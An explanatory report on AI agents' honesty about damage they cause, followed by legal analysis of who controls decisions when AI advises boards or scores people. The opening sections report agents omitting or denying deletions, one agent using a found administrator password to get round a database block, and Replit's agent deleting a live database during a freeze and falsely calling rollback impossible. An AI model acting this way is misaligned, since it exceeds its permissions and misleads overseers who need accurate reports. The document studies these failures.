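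Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that agents often misstate the damage they cause. They would count it as supported if the lower end of the 95% interval for the misstatement rate was above 25%. Agents caused damage in 739 trials of the main experiment. In 172 of these (23.3%), the agent gave no report, claimed that nothing had changed, or named no changed object. The interval ran from 20.4% to 26.5%, so the results did not support the hypothesis.

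In 123 of the 172 cases, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its 15 turns. In the other 49, the agent wrote a report and the scoring software flagged it. The researchers read these 49 reports and found that 23 were accurate. One of the 23 named the table the agent had deleted, but the software flagged it because it also said, correctly, that another table was untouched. The remaining 26 reports missed or denied the damage. They make up 4.2% of the 616 reports that agents wrote in damaging trials.

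Some agents openly reported conduct that readers might expect them to hide. In a secondary run, a database blocked an agent from deleting a table. The agent tried several guessed logins, found an administrator's password stored in the data, and used it to delete the table. It said so plainly in its report.

The 4.2% is a minimum. The software passed a report if it named a changed object and did not seem to claim that nothing had changed. Such a report could still misdescribe the change, and nobody reread the 567 that passed. Missing reports also matter to someone who has to repair the damage. Kaya and colleagues add them to the 26 bad reports and find that about one damaging trial in five ended without a usable account.

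### Why the results differ so much

The gap between 4.2% and 80.4% probably comes mostly from what the researchers looked for. Kaya and colleagues checked whether agents reported something they had changed, while Smyth and colleagues checked whether agents reported something they had left undone. When a user asks an agent to tidy up a database, a deleted table looks like an accomplishment, while an unread file looks like a failure. If training favours reports of success, we would expect agents to mention the deleted table but not the unread file.

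The database tasks were also short. Agents had at most 15 turns, and half of the trials took 11 seconds or less. A dropped table is easy to spot in such a short record, whereas the agents in SWE-chat typically had to summarise dozens of actions.

False denial may be rare in general. In the module-shadowing study, there were three denials in the 62 trials in which the planted code ran, or 4.8%. This is close to the 4.2% for the databases, though the definitions differ and three cases are very few. The high percentages come from the other two faults, omission and overclaiming.

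The models differed too. The main database experiment used four models small enough to run on a laptop, while Smyth and colleagues mostly tested leading commercial systems, which may have had more training that rewards finished-looking reports. But Smyth and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it misled readers about an incomplete review. None of these studies scored the same runs by both methods, which would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the measures.

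### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion and said that it had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database and called a rollback, which restores an earlier version, impossible. He later found that the rollback worked. Ash in *Agents of Chaos* similarly overstated a deletion, claiming that an email was gone when it was still in the mailbox.

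Comparing the report with the action log would have confirmed the deletion but might not have exposed the agent's error about recovery, because recovery depended on Replit's backups and not on anything the agent had done. Lemkin could find out whether the data was recoverable only by consulting another source or trying the rollback. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own guidance that a rollback also reverses database changes, although the passage describes the development environment and not live systems. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

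The agent also said it "panicked" when its queries came back empty. No log can confirm that it panicked, and a model could say this just by imitating how people describe their mistakes.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. None of these measures relies on the agent to report accurately.

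## How does company law find who really controls a company?

Courts dealt with misleading titles long before AI. A person can run a company while calling himself a consultant, and an investor can control one without owning most of its shares. If judges relied on titles, anyone could escape a director's duties by refusing the title. Company law, merger control and data protection law therefore test who has control in practice. These tests serve different purposes and can give different results for the same person.

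### Directors without the title

Section 250 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* defines "director" to include "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". Lawyers call someone a de facto director if she does a director's work without a valid appointment. Under section 251, someone who stays off the board is a shadow director if the company's directors "are accustomed to act" in accordance with her "directions or instructions". De facto and shadow directors can both owe the company a director's duties, and a court can ban either from running companies.

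The Act makes an exception for professional advice. Without this exception, a company's solicitor could become a shadow director just because the board followed her advice. The exception applies only if professional advice is the sole reason for treating her as one, so it wouldn't protect a solicitor who also told the board which creditors to pay.

In the leading case on shadow directors, *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell and another* (2000), the Court of Appeal considered two consultants to a failed travel company. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge had looked for a board in "a subservient role" that exercised no substantial judgement of its own. Lord Justice Morritt rejected that requirement as an addition to the Act's wording. He said Parliament wanted to identify people, other than professional advisers, with "real influence in the corporate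 affairs of the company".

Morritt's judgment makes the test easier to meet. Advice can count as a direction, because both guide the board. The influence need not cover everything the company does. The test can be met even if the directors considered the advice before following it, or made their own decisions when they received none. In most cases it is enough to prove "the communication and its consequence". The parties' own label for their relationship is only one factor.

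Other cases show how much influence is enough. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), the judge required that all the directors, or "a consistent majority of them", be accustomed to following the alleged shadow director, so influence over just one of several directors would not be enough. But influence over a single area of a company's business can be enough if the area is important. In the case summarised in Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd*, the court treated two men as directors or shadow directors because they controlled how three companies spent their trading income and paid their suppliers.

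### Software that wrote the minutes

Courts do not always look past the formal structure. In the UK Supreme Court case *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), Mr Holland ran a business built on 42 companies. Each company's only director was another company, Paycheck Directors, and Mr Holland was a director of that company. Software calculated the 42 companies' dividends, produced purported minutes of their directors' meetings, and added a copy of his signature. When the companies became insolvent, the tax authority argued that he was their de facto director and sought more than £13 million from him and his wife.

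The judges rejected the claim by three to two. The majority held that everything Mr Holland did fell within his role at Paycheck Directors, a separate legal person. Lord Collins accepted that Mr Holland took all the relevant decisions, but held that this did not make him a de facto director of the 42 companies. Lord Walker, dissenting, called it "the most arid formalism" to separate a man's acts in this way. Neither side treated the software as a possible decision-maker, although it had calculated the dividends and written the minutes.

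*Smithton v Naggar* (2014) shows the difference between influence and a director's role. vLex's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors* explains that Mr Naggar chaired the company with just over half the votes in a broker called Hobart and had connections to several of Hobart's major clients. The law blog Corporate Law and Governance reported that the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that he was neither a de facto nor a shadow director of Hobart. Lady Justice Arden wrote that a court must look at what someone did, not at his job title. His honest belief that he was not a director doesn't settle the matter. But a board that consults someone or seeks his approval does not generally make him a director, because he does not make the decision.

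Lawyers disagree about how hard these tests are to meet. In Mayer Brown's *Appeal court guidance on de facto directors* (2014), the solicitor Devi Shah contrasts the "high bar" for de facto directors with the courts' readiness to treat people as shadow directors. Witney, writing on shadow directors' duties, thinks it is "actually quite hard" to become one, because being asked for advice by a board is not enough. In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), Mr Justice Lewison accepted that a lender may monitor a company's spending and attach conditions to further support without running the company.

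### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

UK merger control has more than one level of control, so a regulator can find that a company has a lot of influence without finding that it is in charge. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks at a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market, and recognises three levels:

- *material influence*, the ability to affect the policy materially, for example by vetoing proposals;
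- *de facto control*, the ability to determine the policy;
- *a controlling interest*, which is full legal control.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) applies this scheme to an investor with few formal powers. The CMA began investigating in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA examined whether that influence had increased to de facto control, which would have allowed it to review the partnership as a merger.

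Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and its voting rights mostly gave it the usual investor protections. It once had the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but never used it. The CMA therefore looked at what OpenAI depended on. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, had been its only supplier of computing power, and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property. Internal documents showed that Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

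OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's investigation. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, even though OpenAI could consult its own contracts and correspondence. When it gave the second account, OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which Microsoft's rights mattered, so it had an interest in how the CMA saw the relationship.

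The evidence on Altman's return suggested that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of his dismissal. It then hired him temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA thought he might not have returned without that support. But most of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to resign, so Microsoft's support may not have been enough on its own, even if it was necessary. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". OpenAI had also raised money from other investors and made a deal with Apple.

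In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI, but not de facto control. It relied particularly on recent changes that let OpenAI buy more computing power elsewhere, so the decision doesn't settle whether Microsoft had control in 2023. Outsiders can't easily check the reasoning, because the published version leaves out many of the examples to protect commercial confidentiality.

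### Tesla's 22% stockholder

In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a controlling stockholder who makes a deal with the company may have to prove in court that the deal was fair. Someone with most of the votes is a controlling stockholder. For someone with fewer votes, judges have traditionally asked whether that person actually controlled the company in general or the deal in question.

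In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found that Elon Musk had "transaction-specific control" over the pay award Tesla's board granted him in 2018, and she ordered Tesla to cancel it, according to Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation*. Musk had about 21.9% of the votes. She relied on his dominance as chief executive, his close ties to the directors who were supposed to negotiate with him, and the way he set the terms and timing. Tesla's general counsel, who had been Musk's divorce lawyer, was a main go-between for Musk and the board's committee.

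The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* notes that the court did not address whether Musk was a controlling stockholder. The court therefore neither approved nor rejected McCormick's analysis of control.

Delaware's legislature had already narrowed the test for later cases. Under a statute of March 2025, a controlling stockholder must meet one of three conditions:

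- own or control a majority of the votes;
- have the right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board;
- own or control at least a third of the votes, and have managerial power that makes her position equivalent to a majority holder's.

Musk's 21.9% would not meet the third condition, however dominant he was. With a fixed threshold, investors can know in advance whether their stake is large enough to meet it. But it means that someone with 30% of the votes and a board that always obeys her is not a controlling stockholder unless she has the right to choose most of its members.

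### Who determines how personal data is used

European data protection law calls an organisation a "controller" if it "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A "processor" handles the data on a controller's behalf. Controllers have most of the legal duties, so a supplier has a reason to call itself a processor in its contracts.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in its 2021 guidelines that the facts determine who is a controller. A contract can be evidence, but its labels are not decisive. An organisation that makes the important choices, such as which data to collect, about whom and for how long, is acting as a controller, but a processor can make technical choices, such as which software to use, without becoming one.

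SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, called itself a processor. After September 2001 it gave some of those messages to the US Treasury in response to subpoenas and negotiated the conditions itself. In 2006 European data protection authorities concluded that it was a controller, because it had made decisions about the data that went beyond a processor's role. More recently the ICO found that some suppliers of AI recruitment tools had wrongly classed themselves as processors.

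An organisation can even be a controller of data it never sees. A German training company ran a Facebook page and received only anonymous statistics about the page's visitors. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the company and Facebook were joint controllers, partly because the company could choose the criteria for the statistics.

### Evidence the tests have in common

Although the four tests have different thresholds, much of the evidence is similar. Most of it has an equivalent for AI systems:

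| Evidence | Example from the cases | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated compliance | Directors who usually took a consultant's advice | A board follows the system's recommendations for years |
| Dependence | OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computing power | Staff can no longer do the analysis themselves |
| A veto | Rights to block a company's proposals | No investment goes ahead without the system's support |
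| Control of information | The go-between in Tesla's pay negotiations | Directors read only the system's summaries |
| Unused power | Microsoft's right to appoint a director | An agent has a permission it has never used |

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discusses a real example of a veto in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VITAL, Deep Knowledge Ventures' investment algorithm, was only an observer, but the firm's managing director said the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision "without corroboration by Vital". If the board kept to that agreement, VITAL could stop any investment but could not make one happen. In merger control terms, that would be closer to material influence than to control.

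Unused power counts in merger control, where the test is what an investor can do, but not in the test for shadow directors, because a board can only become accustomed to following instructions that someone gives. An organisation that wants to know what an AI system might do should look at its unused permissions, but to find out who made past decisions, it needs evidence that people followed the system's output.

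Repeated compliance alone, like a high agreement rate, does not establish influence. Morritt's phrase "the communication and its consequence" comes closer to describing influence, because a consequence is something the communication brought about. Courts usually infer that causal link from documents and testimony, since they can't observe what would have happened without the advice.

### A board that always follows its AI adviser

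Suppose the board of a British property company considers 40 purchases over two years. An AI system recommends buying or rejecting each one, and the board follows every recommendation. If a retired developer had sent the same 40 recommendations, a court could well find that he was a shadow director. It wouldn't matter that he called them advice, that the directors discussed each one, or that they made their own decisions about staff and pensions. He might not count as one, however, if he gave the advice in a professional capacity.

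The AI system can't be a shadow director because the definition requires a "person". In UK legislation that word includes human beings and companies, but not software. Bell reaches the same conclusion for Australia, where a director must be an individual aged at least 18. A company can be a shadow director there, but an AI bot can't, because no law has given it legal personality. There is a similar obstacle for Samruk-Kazyna's SKAI in Kazakhstan.

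A court could still look for a person behind the recommendations. Suppose the property company's founder has left the board but writes the model's system prompt, and uses it to favour sellers in which she has a stake. The directors follow the model's recommendations without knowing this. She could argue that they were not accustomed to acting on her instructions, since they did not know she had given any. But under *Deverell* nobody has to prove what either side understood, and "words or conduct" can amount to a direction. In *Re Kaytech International plc* the Court of Appeal also recognised that influence may be concealed. A court might therefore find that she instructed the board through the model, although these cases concerned more direct communication between people.

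The company that supplies the model is less likely to be a shadow director, since it may have thousands of customers and no view on which buildings this one should buy. It would be more likely to count as one if it had configured the system for this board, kept adjusting the recommendations, and profited from particular purchases. Even then, its employees might rely on *Holland* and argue that they acted only for their employer. A parent company that gives the same system to all its subsidiaries has extra protection. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, it does not become their shadow director for the purposes of directors' general duties merely because their boards habitually follow its instructions.

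### The directors' own judgement

Responsibility therefore falls first on the directors who followed the system. In the UK, directors have a duty to exercise independent judgement. They can still take advice, and even agree with it 40 times out of 40, if they make up their own minds each time. But a human adviser can become a shadow director even when the directors think carefully before following the advice, because that still counts as compliance. So the same record could make the retired developer liable without showing that any director had breached the duty to exercise independent judgement.

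Australian law is more detailed, and Bell examines how it protects directors who rely on others. A board can delegate its powers to a committee, an employee or "any other person". Since an AI bot isn't a person, this rule doesn't protect a director who delegates a decision directly to one. If the board delegates to a manager who uses AI, a director may escape responsibility for the result by showing that she had reasonable grounds to think the manager was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether this means competent at the task or at using AI. He also asks whether a manager who simply passes the task on has, in substance, delegated it to the AI.

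Another rule presumes that a director was right to rely on an employee's or expert's advice if she assessed it independently. Assessing advice independently is difficult when nobody can trace how a model reached its answer. Directors can also defend a business judgement if they rationally believed it was in the company's best interests, but the belief must be their own. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use this defence.

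Some of the legal scholars Bell cites argue that directors' duty to act on an informed basis could grow into a duty to consult AI, especially when a decision depends on a lot of data. Bell accepts that AI could help directors check their reasoning, but he thinks requiring them to search everything available online may be too prescriptive. He thinks boards should ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide. He suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI for a report, how they obtained and verified its output, and whether they consider it reliable.

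### Should the test cover AI systems?

The argument for extending the shadow director test to AI systems is that the test aims to find whoever has real influence over a company, so it seems arbitrary to exclude an influential system because it isn't a person. Bell raises the question of whether to extend the test but doesn't answer it, since as a sitting judge he may have to decide such a case. He cites Nadia Banteka, who has argued for a flexible form of legal personhood for AI.

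The strongest reason to refuse is practical. Courts enforce directors' duties by ordering people to pay compensation or banning them from running companies. An AI system normally has no money of its own, and a ban would achieve little if its owner could use the same model under another name. Legal personality could even protect the people behind the system. In *Holland*, the tax authority's claim failed because the majority attributed Mr Holland's acts to a separate company. If an AI system were also a separate legal person, whoever configured it might argue that the decisions were the system's.

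It would make more sense to extend liability to the companies that supply or configure these systems. Bell leaves open whether the supplier, the user or both should be liable, but suggests that the answer might depend on whether the user can modify the system and choose its data. Supplier liability would help most where a supplier had quietly biased the recommendations and careful directors could not have noticed. But suppliers might respond by refusing to serve boards or by charging more. Witney similarly expects lenders and large shareholders to reconsider their position if the law holds them accountable for inadvertently becoming shadow directors.

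Lord Collins thought that Parliament, not the courts, should decide whether to widen the definition of a de facto director to reach people like Mr Holland. The case for leaving this to Parliament is stronger for AI, because a judge would have to widen the meaning of "person" as well. Bell points out that many AI suppliers are based abroad, so even with legislation, an Australian company with a good claim might have trouble bringing it.

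## When does the law treat an AI system's output as the decision?

The tests for directors and controlling stockholders concern influence over a whole company, but someone who is refused a loan usually wants to know whether a person or a program made that decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

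A bank could have an officer sign whatever its software recommends, then argue that the decision was not based "solely" on the software. Two courts considered arguments of this kind in 2023, and both looked beyond who formally made the decision.

### SCHUFA's score and another company's refusal

The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells businesses a score that estimates how likely a person is to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

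Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. To assess the effect on OQ, the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. They concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

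The judges also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation of the score but could not get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

So a score can be the decision even though another company signs the refusal. Once the score counts as the decision, the "solely" requirement is easy to satisfy, because software nearly always produces scores without human help. After the judgment, an investigator therefore mainly has to prove how much the score influences the bank.

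But the evidence that the score influenced decisions was thin. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score's classification rested on a factual finding about how banks behave. That finding is close to an agreement rate for low scores. Suppose 100 applicants have insufficient scores and a bank refuses 97 of them. If it would have refused 90 of the 97 anyway because of their income and bank statements, the score changed only seven outcomes. The phrase "in almost all cases" would apply equally to this bank and to one where the score changed all 97.

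SCHUFA's legal position also depends on how banks use its scores, which it may not see. It could send the same score to two banks, one that automatically refuses applicants based on the score and one that investigates each applicant. Under the judgment's reasoning, the score would be a decision for the first bank's applicants but perhaps not for the second's.

### Uber's risk team in Krakow

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the people in a partly automated process actually did. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had made those decisions. Uber said software only flagged possible fraud and a risk team in Krakow then investigated each case by hand. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

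According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, adds that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Three of the four drivers won their claims for information, but the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse his.

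The ruling shows that Uber could not prove its Krakow team did more than rubber-stamp the software's findings, not that the team actually rubber-stamped them. This fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions.

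On the same day, the court ruled on a request from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, they had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court classed several processes as automated decisions, including fraud scoring and ride assignment. These processes affect what a driver earns, though he may never see them as decisions about him.

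### Tests of what the human reviewer did

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated when an organisation takes it with "no meaningful human involvement". The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations are now freer to automate significant decisions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that automates a significant decision must inform the person affected and let them make representations, contest the decision and have a human intervene. An organisation that wrongly describes a decision as human may therefore deny the person all these safeguards.

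The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, explains what makes involvement meaningful. Reviewers should:

- assess the decision at a point where they can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

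They should do this for every decision. Having designed the system doesn't count as human involvement, and neither do occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions still have none. The ICO also tells organisations to record what the reviewer did. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes similar earlier advice from the ICO that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

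The 2025 Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it has had that opportunity, so her approval would satisfy this test but not the ICO's criteria.

With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a described type of case does, or does not, have meaningful human involvement. This could give businesses certainty, but it could also make the answer depend on an official description rather than on the facts.

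California's privacy regulator took a similar approach to the UK's. Its regulations cover technology that a business uses to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions. The regulator dropped this after businesses objected, so software can now fall outside the rules even if it strongly sways a competent reviewer.

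Separate rules from California's Civil Rights Council have applied to employers since October 2025. They cover software even if it only "facilitates" human decisions about jobs. The employment rules therefore still cover a screening tool when a recruiter is involved, even if that involvement puts the tool outside the privacy rules.

Since 1 July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal of care on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". This addresses the families' concern about nH Predict, that a physician's signature might add nothing to a program's forecast. But a signed statement that the director used independent judgement is another self-description. An inspector would still need to know which records the director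 opened and whether those records gave independent grounds for the refusal.

### Tests of what the output changed

Colorado's new law covers an AI system because of its influence on a decision, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act by then. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

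The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that can "materially influence" decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and must affect the outcome. The bill lists ranking, scoring, recommending and constraining the options as ways an output can affect the outcome.

The 2024 act had required only that an output be "capable of altering the outcome", which an investigator can show from how a process is designed. To show that an output did affect an outcome, the investigator needs to know what would have happened without it, which is the counterfactual in the definition of influence. A regulator might find this hard to prove for any single applicant, so the law lets the state's attorney general adopt presumptions and "objective indicators" of material influence.

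A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. After a refusal, it has 30 days to describe the system's role, and the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report for London's local authorities, distinguishes between human review as a test of whether a decision is solely automated and human review as an organisation's duty. In Colorado it is only a duty, so an employer can't escape the law by adding a reviewer.

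The definition leaves a gap for summaries that influence a decision by how they present information. Colorado exempts the use of a system to summarise or organise information for a person if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that opens with one missed payment could sway a loan officer as much as a low score would, but a lender might argue that the summary is exempt because it contains no inference.

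The EU's AI Act uses similar words for a different purpose. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those with listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit. Article 6(3), quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. An amending law in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

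| Rule | Operative words | Evidence needed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | How strongly the decision relies on the output, and what any reviewer did | In force |
| UK *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | "no meaningful human involvement" | The reviewer's authority, timing and work on each case | In force since 5 February 2026; the ICO published its guidance as a draft |
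| California privacy regulations | "substantially replace" human decision-making | The reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | may not "rely solely on recommendations" | The medical director's own review of each refusal | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Whether the output affected the outcome | Applies from 1 January 2027, subject to a legal challenge |
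| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "not materially influencing the outcome" | The provider's stated purpose and its assessment | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

These rules would apply differently to the invented lender's two branches. In Branch A, the officer reads the application, forms her own view first and is free to disagree, so her involvement would probably count as meaningful in the UK and California. In Branch B, she starts from a completed form and has to justify any departure from it. The lender could say she has authority to refuse the recommendation, but it would struggle to show that she examines the file each time.

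Colorado's law could cover both branches, because even a careful officer may sometimes change her mind after reading the recommendation. Under the AI Act, the adviser would be high-risk wherever the lender installed it, because the Act lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness and the adviser profiles applicants.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

SCHUFA became responsible for a decision because its customers relied on its score. American discrimination law can also apply to a supplier, by treating it as the employer's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. They all rejected him. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer and that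 its customers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's main claims against Workday to proceed. An employer's agent can be liable under federal discrimination law if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not merely applying employers' criteria. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer may use for hiring without the software's maker taking part in the choice. She saw no reason to distinguish between delegating the work to software and delegating it to a person.

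In one of Mobley's examples, a rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that nobody read his application, but the rejection could have come from either a tool that evaluated him or a fixed rule set by the employer, such as a required qualification. Lin had to assume that his factual allegations were true, so Mobley's lawyers still needed evidence of how the tools worked and how each employer had configured them.

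In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which applicants over 40 across the country could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

The idea that a supplier can be an agent has since entered legislation. California's Civil Rights Council rules define an agent to include someone who uses automated software to carry out an employer's traditional functions. In Colorado, a developer and a deployer can share liability for discrimination according to their relative fault. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to check their contracts with AI suppliers, because the new law voids clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

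### When the provider's description settles the classification

Under the AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must classify the system before anyone uses it. There is no record of decisions to examine at that stage, so the Act relies on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. All four conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption also depend on what the system "is intended to" do.

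If a provider's manual says a tool is not for hiring but its advertisements promise better hires, the advertisements also count in determining the tool's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are meant to help companies apply these rules, but they are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. In *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, VinciWorks expects regulators to read the exemption narrowly. The Commission has promised the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

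Under Article 25 of the Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose from the one described and the system becomes high-risk as a result. Suppose a supplier sells a tool that converts CVs into a common format, which is a narrow procedural task, and an employer connects it to a language model that ranks the applicants. The employer is now responsible for a high-risk system. The supplier generally isn't, although it may have to cooperate and supply information.

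Cases are harder when nobody makes a deliberate change. Suppose a different tool only flags CVs with missing dates, and busy recruiters gradually stop reading the flagged ones. The tool's effect on applicants has changed, but its software and instructions have not. Article 25 does not make clear whether a habit can "modify" an intended purpose. The GDPR could still apply, because an applicant would only have to show that the flag had in practice become the reason for her rejection.

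Colorado law also considers how a system was described, mainly when dividing responsibility. A developer is liable for discrimination only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or contracted for. A deployer that uses it for something else remains liable for its own conduct. This seems fair to a developer that could not have foreseen the use. It also gives developers a reason to describe their systems narrowly, though a narrow manual offers limited protection because advertising and configuration also count.

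Relying on a stated purpose lets a company know its duties before launch and lets a regulator check a document, which takes less work than investigating thousands of decisions. But a description written before launch can't include what users later do.

### Can a duty of human review make things worse?

Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for human oversight of public-sector algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to a human reviewer instead of showing that the system is fit for use, and they let agencies and suppliers blame the reviewer for errors.

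His objection is strongest where human involvement takes a decision outside the rules. Under Article 22, a company that adds a credible reviewer avoids the restrictions on automated decisions, even if the underlying score is poor. Adding a reviewer would help the company much less under Colorado's law, which still covers the system as long as it materially influences the outcome.

Defenders of human review can reply that outsiders can check it if the law is specific enough. The ICO's criteria refer to training, authority, timing and records, all of which leave evidence. The Uber case supports this view, since the appeal judges asked for evidence of the Krakow team's work and found it inadequate. But these checks test whether someone reviewed a decision, and a reviewer can meet every criterion and still miss errors.

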